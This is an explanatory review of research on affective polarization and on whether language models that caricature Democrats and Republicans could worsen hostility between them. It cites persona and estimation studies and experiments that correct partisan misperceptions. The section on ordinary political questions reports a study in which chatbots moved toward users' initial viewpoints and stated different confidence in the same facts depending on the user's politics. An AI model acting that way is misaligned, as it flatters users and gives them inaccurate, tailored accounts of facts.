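# Could AI assistants that exaggerate what partisans believe increase hostility between parties?

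## Affective polarization and mistaken beliefs about the other party

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and how warmly they feel toward the other one. Political scientists have studied it most closely in the United States, where two parties dominate and a national survey has tracked feelings about both since the 1960s. Over that time, Americans have become much colder toward the party they do not support (the out-party). On average, they also mistakenly think its supporters (out-partisans) are more extreme and more absorbed in politics than researchers find when they survey them.

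AI assistants may add to the problem, because the large language models behind them often exaggerate too when asked to describe or imitate a Democrat or a Republican. They can portray a party's supporters as more extreme, more uniform or more hostile than surveys show. If millions of users see and believe these portrayals, hostility between the parties could grow. Researchers have so far studied the parts of this process separately. Their studies have almost always used American participants, so the findings may not carry over to countries with other party systems.

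### Dislike and disagreement

The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* page describes affective polarization as "a measure of emotion, not of policy." Two people can agree almost entirely about taxes or immigration and still think each other selfish or untrustworthy. Bankert and Zingher (2026) note in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* that scholars increasingly recognize that strong partisanship does not inevitably produce hostility toward the other party.

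Disagreement may still cause much of the dislike, though political scientists differ on this. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) set out one influential account, in which parties work like teams and belonging to one is enough to make people dislike the other. If that fully explained the dislike, it would matter little whether people knew what the other party's supporters believe.

*Through the ideology of the beholder* (Homola, Rogowski and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a December 2016 survey experiment in which about 1,500 Americans read a description of an imaginary new neighbor. One group read that the neighbor volunteered in local campaigns, with no party stated. A second group learned that the neighbor belonged to the opposing party. A third group also learned some of the neighbor's views, such as the Democrat's belief that everyone should drive an electric car or the Republican's belief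 that humans and dinosaurs had walked the earth together. The party label alone had little effect on people's willingness to befriend the neighbor, hire them or share a meal. Adding the views reduced it significantly.

This gives some support to the view that exaggerated portrayals do harm, because the third description is close to a caricature. But the researchers described a single neighbor and stated that person's views as fact. An assistant that describes Republicans in general makes a claim about tens of millions of strangers, and the user may not believe it.

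### Measuring dislike with the feeling thermometer

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. They subtract the rating people give the other party from the rating they give their own. The longest American series comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a national survey that began in 1948. According to the University of Arizona's figures, partisans in 1978 rated their own party 70.7 on average and the other party 48.0, a difference of 22.7. In 2024 the ratings were 70.1 and 20.6, a difference of 49.5. Nearly all of the increase comes from colder ratings of the other party.

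The true rise is probably somewhat smaller than those two scores suggest. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) separates people who spoke to a live interviewer from those who filled in the survey themselves. The second group rates the out-party roughly 6 to 8 degrees lower, since people tend to soften negative opinions in front of an interviewer. The ANES relied on interviewers for most of its history. In live interviews alone, the out-party rating was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. The question also changed after 1982, from asking about "Democrats" and "Republicans" to asking about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party," which draw lower ratings. Neither change can explain the drop from 31 to 26, so the decline looks real.

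More recent figures come from a different question, about trust. *How Americans’ Views Have Changed Under Trump* (Center for Communication and Civic Renewal, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, 5% of Democrats trusted the Republicans in their own state somewhat or completely, and 7% of Republicans trusted the Democrats in theirs. Distrust had risen in both parties since fall 2024. Even so, only 5% of respondents agreed that violence against political enemies is permissible, with no detectable difference between the parties.

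The thermometer's main weakness is that a respondent asked about "the Republican Party" may rate its politicians rather than its ordinary voters. Research cited by Good Authority suggests that people think mainly of leaders and activists. The thermometer could therefore fail to detect the effect of an AI assistant that caricatures ordinary voters, because the caricature could change what users think of those voters without changing how they rate the party.

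Asking about ordinary people helps only partly. In *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) report a 2019 experiment in which they told participants they were rating ordinary people, but randomly varied how those people were described. Participants gave 32 degrees to out-partisans with strong ideological views who often talk about politics. They gave 47 to moderates who occasionally talk about it and 56, which is warmer than neutral, to moderates who rarely do. When the question didn't describe a particular kind of person, ratings were close to those for the first group, only 0.04 higher on a combined scale from 0 to 1. People who hear just "Democrats" or "Republicans" seem to picture the other side's most committed activists.

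Another problem with thermometer ratings is that respondents face no consequences for their answers. Fiorina (2024) compares this to asking sports fans about a rival team's fans, where many would say zero as a way of cheering for their own side. A low rating shows coldness, but other evidence is needed to show hatred. Comparisons between countries still rely on thermometers. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* puts the ratings from every country on a common scale from 0 to 10, though countries with many parties have no single "other party" to rate.

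Experiments often report the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose that thermometer ratings have an SD of 20 degrees. People who read a caricature of the out-party rate it at 26 on average, and a comparison group that read nothing rates it at 30, so d = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the comparison group feels warmer toward the out-party than about 58% of those who read the caricature. With an SD of 25, the same 4 degrees would give a d of only 0.16, so converting d back into degrees requires knowing the SD.

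### What people get wrong about each other

A partisan misperception is the difference between what people think supporters of the other party are like or believe and what surveys of those supporters show. Some misperceptions are large. In a 2018 study by Ahler and Sood, quoted by Druckman and colleagues, Democrats guessed that 44.1% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year. The true share was 2.2%, a misperception of 41.9 percentage points. Republicans guessed that 43.5% of Democrats belong to a labor union, when 10.5% do.

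Misperceptions about ideology and political engagement bear more directly on caricature. Druckman and colleagues asked 550 people to classify the typical Democrat and the typical Republican, and compared the answers with how participants in the same study classified themselves. In 69% of answers, the typical partisan was a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, but only 38% of partisans classified themselves that way. The paper reports this as people thinking that 69% of partisans are ideologues, which goes slightly beyond the data because each person classified only one typical member of each party. The answers were still mistaken, since 51% of partisans called themselves moderates and a typical one should therefore be a moderate. People also overestimated engagement. In 64% of answers, the typical out-partisan talked about politics frequently, while 27% of partisans said they did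 so.

A meta-perception is a belief about how the other side sees one's own side. Druckman and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which Democrats and Republicans each overestimated how much the other party disliked them. Suppose Republicans expect Democrats to rate them at 10 degrees, but Democrats actually rate them at 25. Republicans' meta-perception is then 15 degrees too low. An assistant could worsen this error by making its imitation Democrat sound contemptuous of Republicans, even if it misstated nobody's policy views.

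The kind of stereotype may matter as much as how exaggerated it is. In *The Partisan Next Door*, Busby, Howat and colleagues (2021) found that polarization was highest among people who think of the parties in terms of personal traits, and lower among those who think in terms of issues. Describing Republicans as cruel or Democrats as smug might therefore increase hostility more than overstating their positions on taxes.

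### Why people exaggerate most on the issues they care about

*Stereotypes and Politics* (Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang, 2020) found that people exaggerate the differences between the parties more on the issues that matter most to them. The paper used ANES surveys from 1980 to 2000, with about 10,500 Democrats and Republicans. Respondents placed themselves and each party on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative) on issues such as defense spending and aid to minorities. The real difference between the two parties' supporters averaged about 1 point on domestic issues and 0.7 on defense, but respondents put it at 1.7 on average. They saw a gap about 0.3 points, or 16%, larger on whichever issue they had named as the country's most important problem.

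Part of that extra 16% is accurate, because the parties differ more on prominent issues, and controlling for this shrinks the effect by almost a third. The rest remains when comparing the same person's answers on different issues, adjusted for how prominent each issue was that year.

The explanation on offer is that people judge a group by whatever sets it apart. If a view is more common among Republicans than among Democrats, it comes to mind easily when someone thinks of Republicans, and so seems more widespread than it is. The model puts this as a rule:

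believed share ∝ true share × (share in this party ÷ share in the other party)^θ

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to," and θ is the strength of stereotyping. At θ = 0 beliefs are accurate. The economists estimate θ at about 0.3 for issues that are not on people's minds and 0.4 for issues that are. In an invented example, 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats hold a hard-right view on some issue, 10% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats hold a hard-left one, and everyone else is in the middle. The ratio for the hard-right view is 3. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, people would believe that 38% of Republicans hold it when θ is 0.3, and 41% when θ is 0.4. The exaggeration grows out of a real difference. According to the abstract of the same research under its later title, *Issue Salience and Political Stereotypes*, perceived differences are predictable from actual ones,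 especially from how common extreme attitudes are in each party.

Bordalo and colleagues used the end of the Cold War to test whether people exaggerate party differences more on issues that have their attention. In less than four years, the share of Americans who named a domestic issue as the most pressing rose from 45% to almost 80%. Relative to the real differences, perceived differences between the parties then grew by more than 15% on domestic issues and fell by about 25% on external ones such as defense. After the attacks of September 2001, attention returned to external issues and the pattern reversed. Politicians and partisan media may have contributed by taking sharper positions on whatever was in the news, and the economists accept that both explanations are probably partly right. They are less persuaded that people exaggerate because they dislike the other side, since strong and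 weak partisans showed similar distortions.

The study's data are old, and the ANES questions were about where the parties stand, so it is again unclear whether respondents were thinking of politicians or voters. A one-SD increase in the perceived gap between the parties was correlated with an affective polarization score 6.6 degrees higher. Perceiving a larger gap could increase dislike, but dislike could also lead people to perceive a larger gap.

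### From an assistant's answer to a lasting change in feeling

For AI assistants to increase hostility between the parties by this route, six things have to happen in order:

1. An assistant exaggerates what a party's supporters are like or believe.
2. Users meet the portrayal in ordinary use, which requires that they ask for something that brings it out.
3. The portrayal is more extreme than what those users already believed.
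4. They accept it, at least in part.
5. Their feelings toward the out-party or its supporters worsen as a result.
6. The change lasts beyond the conversation.

An assistant that exaggerates the differences between the parties makes a user's beliefs less accurate only if it exaggerates more than the user already does. For example, a user might think the parties are 1.7 points apart on an issue where the real difference is 1 point. If an assistant implies a difference of 1.4 points and the user believes it, the user's view becomes more accurate. People already exaggerate most on the issues they care about, so an assistant has to exaggerate more on those issues to make their beliefs less accurate.

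The thermometer results are also weaker evidence for the fifth link than they might appear. Druckman and colleagues showed that people rate moderates more warmly than ideologues, but not that correcting people's beliefs about how many out-partisans are ideologues changes how they feel about the party. They name the effect of such corrections as the next thing to study, and later experiments have tested it.

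If any of the six links fails, the effect does not occur, even if the other five are strong. No study has yet followed the same people through all six.

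## How far language models exaggerate partisans

Whether a language model exaggerates depends heavily on the task, and researchers have tested three. In the first, estimation, the model states where a party stands, for example by placing the Republican Party on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, researchers use a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a typical Republican, and the model fills in a survey or writes posts in that role. In the third, which is closest to everyday use, someone asks an ordinary political question, such as whether immigration lowers wages, and the assistant answers in its own voice.

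There is good evidence that language models exaggerate partisans' views when asked to estimate them or to answer as a partisan. Much of it comes from researchers testing whether models could stand in for survey respondents, rather than studying what ordinary users read. There is less evidence on ordinary answers, and nearly all of it concerns the views an assistant expresses or supports, not how it portrays each party's supporters.

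The gap ratio makes results easier to compare. It is the difference between the parties that a source reports, divided by the difference that surveys find. If surveys find supporters of the two parties 1 point apart on a scale and a model puts them 2 points apart, the gap ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the source exaggerates the difference.

### Estimating where a party stands

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten issues from the ANES, including defense spending, health insurance and abortion. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers compared the answers with where each party's supporters placed themselves. They also compared them with where human respondents had placed the parties, which let them check whether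 models exaggerate more than people do.

Their measure rests on the same idea as the stereotyping rule of Bordalo and colleagues, in which people overweight whatever sets a group apart. For averages, it takes a simple form:

E′(R) = (1 + γ)E(R) − γE(D)

E(R) and E(D) are the real average positions of Republicans and Democrats, with higher numbers being more conservative. E′(R) is where a model or person places Republicans. The formula can also be written as E′(R) = E(R) + γ[E(R) − E(D)]. The estimate places Republicans too far from Democrats by γ times the real difference between the parties, so a γ of 0 means no error.

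The study calculates γ from the placements of Republicans only. To get a gap ratio, one has to assume that the error about Democrats is a mirror image:

E′(D) = (1 + γ)E(D) − γE(R)

Subtracting this from the first formula gives:

E′(R) − E′(D) = (1 + 2γ)[E(R) − E(D)]

The gap ratio is then 1 + 2γ. Jeoung and colleagues report an average γ of 0.44 for people and 0.89 for GPT-4, so the gap ratios are 1.88 and 2.78. Suppose that on some issue Republicans really average 5 and Democrats 3.5, a difference of 1.5 points. Someone with a γ of 0.44 would place them at 5.66 and 2.84, which is 2.82 points apart. GPT-4 would place them at about 6.34 and 2.17, or 4.17 points apart.

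γ varied widely around these averages from issue to issue. GPT-4's γ ranged from 0 on government aid to Black Americans to 2.36 on abortion. People's γ ranged from −0.95 on the rights of accused criminals, where they put Republicans too far to the left, to 3.26 on women's rights. The women's rights figure is so large mainly because the real difference between the parties was only 0.27 points, so even a modest error produces a large γ.

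Adding up the gaps across all ten questions before dividing avoids this problem, and the study reports most of the averages needed. Supporters' own positions were 1.07 points apart on average, while people placed the parties 1.52 points apart, so the gap ratio was only 1.4. The GPT-4 figure in the last column below comes from a separate check with ten runs per question.

| | Average γ | Gap ratio from 1 + 2γ | Gap ratio from the summed gaps |
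|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The models exaggerated more than people did on either calculation. In the ten-run check, GPT-4 placed Republicans 0.46 points too far right and Democrats 1.46 points too far left. About three quarters of its error therefore concerned Democrats, so the mirror-image assumption doesn't hold exactly.

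The true exaggeration may have been smaller. The models answered a question about where "the Republican Party" stands, but the study compares their answers with where Republican voters placed themselves. A party's politicians and platform are often further from the center than its voters, so an accurate placement of the party could still count as exaggeration. People answered the same question about the parties, so this problem alone can't explain why the models' gaps were larger than theirs.

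Timing might explain some of the models' exaggeration. The human answers come from an ANES file that pools surveys from several decades, while the models learned from more recent text and may have been describing today's more divided parties. People's guesses date from the same years as the self-placements, so this mismatch doesn't affect them.

The six models are also old; the newest, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024. Their results depended on the subject. On a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty and fairness, the average γ was 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and negative for Llama 3 8B.

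### Prompts that reduce stereotyping in estimates

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt. One warned the model about the tendency to overestimate whatever is distinctive about a group. Another asked it to give reasons for its answer. The third gave the model its first answer along with the warning and told it to revise that answer.

A score called κ measures this exaggeration. It is based on the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's responses. κ is the number of times more often the model gives that answer for Republicans than for Democrats, divided by the share of real Republicans who hold the view. A high score means that the model treats a fairly uncommon view as typical of the party.

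On the ANES questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with revision, drops of 71% to 78%. GPT-3.5's fell from 69 to between 19 and 41. The κ calculated from the survey answers themselves was 18, so both models still stereotyped after every change. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 started at about 11 and had little room to improve, and the warning raised Llama 3's κ to 17.

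A 78% drop in κ doesn't mean that GPT-4's picture of the parties became 78% more accurate. κ is very high when a model always gives one answer for Republicans and a different one for Democrats, even if the two answers are close together on the scale. Some of the drop could therefore come from more varied answers, with little change in the average distance between the parties. It's still encouraging that a short instruction had any effect. Users are unlikely to type such a warning themselves, but a company could add one to every conversation without retraining the model.

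### Answering as a partisan

Persona prompts became popular as a cheap substitute for polling. Researchers prompt a model to answer a pollster's questions as, for example, a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had personas based on ANES respondents fill in feeling thermometers. According to the summary in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), the overall averages resembled human ones, but within subgroups the personas were more partisan than the real respondents.

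Michailidis and colleagues then looked for the part of the prompt that caused the exaggeration. They turned respondents to the 2020 ANES into written personas with an age, income, ideology, party, past vote and hobbies. The personas also said "You hate" any group the respondent had rated at 10 degrees or below and "You love" any group rated at 90 or above. With these full personas, the thermometer gap was 15 points larger than in the ANES. The gap matched the survey when the researchers deleted the love and hate statements, and fell below it when they also deleted party and past vote.

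Much of the 15 points therefore came from the wording of the prompt. It expressed a low thermometer rating as "hate", which is a strong word for it, and the model's answers reflected the word's literal meaning. A user who asks an assistant to talk like a typical Republican supplies no such list, so this number probably doesn't apply to casual role-play.

The same experiment produced a more worrying result for that kind of use. Every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican personas described Democrats the same way. Deleting the love and hate statements barely changed this pattern, which weakened only when the party label was deleted too. The ANES has no comparable questions, so there is no gap ratio for traits, but real partisans are very unlikely to be unanimous. Busby and colleagues linked stereotypes about personal traits to more polarization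 than any other kind of stereotype. A user who met these personas would also get a bleak impression of what the other side thinks of them. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers report consistent results from three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

Recent models still exaggerate partisans' views. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, including party and ideology. The gap ratio was 1.39 to 1.84 for Qwen3.8-27B, depending on the survey, and 1.56 to 1.76 for Gemma 4. It was 2.23 for GPT-6.1 Sol, tested in October 2026. Comparing two samples of real people in the same way gives a ratio of 0.98 to 1.09, so chance doesn't explain the models' higher ratios.

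The personas were also too uniform. Within each party, the opinions of GPT-6.1 Sol's personas varied only 41% as much as those of real respondents. Their views on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real respondents' views. Someone who talked to several of the Republican personas would hear roughly the same opinions each time, which misrepresents the party even when the average position is right.

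GPT-6.1 Sol's figures call for some caution. It was tested on only one of the three surveys, which had 622 online respondents and came from a study published in 2018. It also answered all 14 questions together, which may have made its answers more consistently partisan. The other two models had their lowest gap ratios, 1.39 and 1.56, on the most recent survey, a national sample from 2024. Models may appear to exaggerate more when compared with the older surveys because the parties have since moved apart, although the questions also differed.

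People's own gap ratio was about 1.4 in the data of Jeoung and colleagues, so these results leave the effect on users uncertain. A person who took GPT-6.1 Sol's imitations as typical might imagine a wider gap than before, but their beliefs might hardly change if they relied on Qwen's imitations for the 2024 survey. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

Bang and colleagues told models that real people often hold mixed views, and also tried longer life stories and more randomness in the output. These changes weakened the excessive correlations between issues, but mostly by making each persona less consistent. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers switched sides. With these changes, 15% to 18% of the answers from Qwen's personas did. Giving each persona its own lasting departures from the party line, such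 as being somewhat more conservative than fellow Democrats on climate, worked better. Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues then came close to human ones.

### Whether models caricature one party more

The best-known evidence that models treat the parties differently comes from imitations of real social media users. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) picked 1,186 people who had posted about the 2024 presidential election on X and had six models reply to the posts these people had replied to. In one version, they gave the models only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 to 1. In the other, they gave the models the user's name, bio and 30 earlier posts.

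Most models were not very partisan when given only the number. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republican users took the Republican side about 45% of the time. This rose to 95% when it was also given the earlier posts. The posts also made moderates look like partisans, since the share of neutral replies on behalf of neutral users fell from 71% to 13%.

The imitations overused the real users' most recognizable habits. Of the real posts, 87% had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, but about half of Mistral's replies used them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as the real users, and slogans such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. An automated classifier rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic, and the rate for Google's models was higher once they were given a user's posts.

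Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerated both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but caricatured right-leaning users more. Some newer evidence points the same way. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested models' predictions of how individual Americans would answer a question about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 answer categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini were also less accurate for Republicans. The imbalance was greatest in Claude, which also shifted its predictions furthest toward skepticism about vaccines. Claude may therefore have overstated Republicans' doubts about vaccines.

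This probably isn't a general rule, since which party is portrayed less accurately seems to depend on the model and the subject. Differences between groups were smaller on the other question in that study, and in the work of Jeoung and colleagues, GPT-4's estimates were further off for Democrats. Heavy users of X during an election are also a poor guide to how a model would portray an ordinary Republican.

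Models also differ in the kind of hostility they attribute to partisans. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave partisan personas briefing material and compared how their opinions changed with how people's did. On statements about the other party, such as that its members "just don't know enough," GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people. Gemini's personas changed much as people did on those statements, but moved in the opposite direction when the same statements were about their own party. The study concludes that GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as despising the other side, while Gemini stereotypes them as favoring their own. The first stereotype is more likely to make users think the other side despises them.

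In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the chatbots that researchers built to speak for each party also expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented.

### Why models exaggerate

Language models seem to exaggerate partisans' views partly because, like people, they estimate a group's views from what sets it apart. Jeoung and colleagues illustrate this with defense spending, measured on a scale where 7 means a large increase. Republicans most often answered 4, the midpoint, which 28% of them chose. The answer that most distinguished them from Democrats was 6, which Republicans gave 2.36 times as often. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.01 points too high on this question, and GPT-4 placed them 1.36 points too high. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, the most common Republican answer was also the most distinctive, and no model for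 which they report this comparison was off by more than 0.89 points. This pattern fits the theory, though it comes from only two questions.

Training text is another likely cause, since people who write about politics online are rarely typical voters. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) measured hostility toward outsiders in the output of 56 models, now old, by having them complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are." They also trained some of the smaller models further on posts by partisan Twitter users. "They are" sentences had 82% higher odds of being negative than "We are" sentences before this training, and 550% higher odds afterward. The extra training no longer had this effect when the researchers removed posts that praised the writer's own group or attacked others. This is good evidence that partisan text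 can make a model's output more hostile, because the researchers changed the text and measured the result. The prompts didn't mention parties, however, so the study doesn't show how a model would describe Republicans or Democrats.

The prompt then determines how much of this material appears in the model's answers. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats every political statement in a persona as something to act on, even if the real person seldom thinks about politics. A survey records someone's opinion on abortion but not whether they care about it, and the persona makes that opinion a fixed part of the character. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the persona didn't weaken the effect. Nudo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models' imitations became more extreme when they had more political posts to work from.

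Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, raise another possibility, that a model told to be a Republican may answer as outsiders imagine a Republican would. As a remedy, they had models first write a long life story in the form of an interview, typically about 2,500 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and then answer as the person in it. With these stories, the answers about each party matched those of real partisans up to 87% more closely than with earlier methods. The method worked best with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

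It's less clear what that later training does to exaggeration. Hu and colleagues found less hostility toward outsiders in models trained to follow instructions. When Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 70B with its base version, 40% of the placements were the same, and where they differed, the chat version more often exaggerated Republican positions. These findings could both be right, because training can teach a model to avoid insults without making it more accurate about what a party's supporters think. The Llama comparison covers only one old model and ten questions about each party.

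### Answers to ordinary political questions

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on March 28, 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots' ordinary answers may pull people toward the center. His evidence drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). According to a critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, half of them with views taken from survey data, and discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion by giving their original position a weight of 80% and the chatbot's response a weight of 20%. The calculated opinions shifted away from the most extreme positions and toward moderate views closer to those of experts.

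The weighting produces much of this result. Suppose a simulated user is at 7 on a 7-point scale and the chatbot answers at 4. The new opinion is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, however persuasive the conversation was. Rosen-Birch objects that the experiment cited to support the 20% weight tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and most assistants have no such instructions. This is a fair criticism of the size of the shift, but it doesn't affect the finding that the chatbots' answers were more moderate than the views of the most extreme users. Even that finding depends on simulated users, and models playing partisans tend to be too extreme.

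*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, reports, in apparent contrast, that ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. The users in this study were also language models, which discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety and revealed their politics only indirectly. The chatbots recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme users.

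Chatbots can tailor their answers in this way and still be more moderate than the people they talk to. Suppose a chatbot normally answers at 4, but answers at 5 for a user at 7 and at 3 for a user at 1. It tells the two users different things, as *AI Pandering* found, but it is closer to the center than either of them, as Burn-Murdoch found. Neither study measured how real people respond, which determines whether the users end up closer together.

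Tailoring can also affect answers to questions that have little to do with the user's stated views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT-4o a few opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs, through either its memory or its custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new conversations. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more for accounts with conservative opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more for accounts with liberal ones. The study was small and relied partly on the researchers' reading of the answers, but it suggests that ChatGPT inferred a whole political outlook from four opinions, much as people do when they assume that partisans agree with their party on everything.

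### How moderate advice can coexist with a caricature

An assistant can give balanced advice on immigration and still exaggerate what Republicans and Democrats think about it. Advice about policy draws on evidence and arguments, and companies train their models to be careful with it, but a model imitating a Republican has to draw on whatever it associates with Republicans. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) found this contrast within the same models. When the models played a social media user with no stated politics, they mostly declined to endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. When they played a left-leaning or right-leaning user, their endorsements became more polarized, especially for those messages.

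In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, it ranks the two correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the pattern while the model was writing changed the political character of the text. If larger assistants work similarly, such a pattern could have little effect on an answer about tax policy until the user mentions a party. However, Tam found the pattern using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, so it reflects how politicians write, and a model that relied on it to imitate a voter would make that voter sound like a politician.

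Even balanced answers could exaggerate what partisans believe. An assistant that explains both sides of a debate may label them "the Republican view" and "the Democratic view," though many supporters of each party are somewhere in between. Company tests of even-handedness could miss this, because a model that exaggerates both parties equally still treats them alike.

Making a user's opinions more moderate also doesn't guarantee warmer feelings toward the other party. For example, a Republican at 6 on a 7-point scale might think that Democrats are at 3. If conversations with an assistant move the user to 5.6 but also lead them to place Democrats at 2.2, the user is more moderate, yet the distance they see between themselves and Democrats has grown from 3 points to 3.4.

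No published audit appears to test how late-2026 models describe a party's supporters when a user asks an ordinary question without requesting an imitation, which is the evidence most relevant to whether everyday use spreads caricatures. Bang and colleagues tested a model from late 2026, but only with persona prompts. Studies of related questions use earlier models and give little reason to assume that the exaggeration seen with persona prompts carries over in full to ordinary questions. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared the emotions that people and three models associate with the parties. People linked Republicans with anger, disgust and fear, and Democrats with trust and joy. The models made much weaker distinctions, and all three associated more trust with Republicans than with Democrats. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of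 Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked how strongly models associated traits such as "honest" and "competent" with Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. A model could describe all three politicians fairly and still give users a false picture of their voters.

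## Experiments that change what people believe about the other party

An assistant that exaggerates what partisans believe can increase hostility only if users accept the portrayal and like the other party less because of it. In most experiments on this question, researchers instead tell people that members of the other party are less extreme than they had thought, then measure whether hostility falls. These corrections usually change beliefs a lot but change dislike much less, and in some experiments not at all. Few researchers have deliberately made people's beliefs about the other party worse, and the most direct attempt changed what people believed without making them more hostile.

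### Correcting beliefs about who supports each party

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, tested whether people dislike the other party partly because they overestimate how many of its supporters are, for example, rich or unionized. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group estimated how many of the other party's supporters belonged to each of four social groups and then learned the true figures. Another made the same estimates but never saw the true figures. The control group gave its opinions of the other party before making any estimates.

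People accepted the corrections. In one experiment, participants who had seen the true figures repeated their estimates at the end, and their average error fell from 27.7 percentage points to 6.1.

Their feelings changed less. In an experiment with 1,036 people, partisans who learned the true figures rated the out-party 6.4 degrees warmer than the control group did, whose average rating was about 27. But partisans who only estimated the figures also rated it about 5 degrees warmer, so learning the true figures added just 1.5 degrees. With about 270 partisans in each group, that added effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 degrees colder to 5 degrees warmer.

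Ahler and Sood think that writing down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture of the party is. That may be part of the explanation, but people's estimates were still far too high. On average, participants in this experiment thought 37% of Republicans earned more than $250,000, when the true share was 2%. Most of the extra warmth therefore came from something other than accurate information. A general improvement in mood can't explain it either, because participants' feelings about their own party didn't change.

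The correction also made the out-party seem less extreme. Participants placed the typical out-partisan on four issue scales whose ends lay well outside mainstream politics. For example, one end of the tax scale was a 100% tax on all income above a certain amount. The control group chose the extreme end in 35% of answers, and the group that learned the true figures chose it in 29%.

In another experiment, with 821 people, Ahler and Sood measured social distance, meaning how unhappy people would be if, for example, a relative married someone from the other party. The correction reduced it by 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the four questions was about an honorary degree for George W. Bush or Bill Clinton, so the scale doesn't measure only feelings about ordinary voters.

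A separate survey of Californians gives another reason to expect small effects. People who overestimated these groups the most felt more distant from the out-party, but the size of their errors accounted for only 2% of the variation in social distance. Even if misperceptions about who supports a party cause dislike, most of the variation must have other causes.

### Correcting beliefs about how the other side reacts

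In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) had participants read about a party trying to change a rule to its advantage, such as forcing a governor from the other party to disclose their taxes. Some read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and said how much they disliked it themselves. The guesses were much more negative than the real reactions.

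The error was about as large when the researchers called the parties just "Party A" and "Party B." But people guessed the other side's reaction fairly accurately when a party did something cooperative. People therefore seem to expect hostility from political opponents in general, apart from anything they have heard about Democrats or Republicans. An assistant might trigger that expectation by presenting an issue as a contest between the parties, even if every fact in its answer is correct.

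In the correction experiment, some of the 1,122 participants saw their own guess next to the other side's real average reaction. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that out-partisans were "purposefully obstructing" the process in question. The correction lowered agreement by about 4 points out of 100, or 0.16 SD, and by more among people whose guesses had been furthest off. A week later, Lees and Cikara found no credible sign of the effect among the 73% who came back. They consider the follow-up too small to be conclusive. Its question was also about obstruction in general, while the original question was about one specific dispute.

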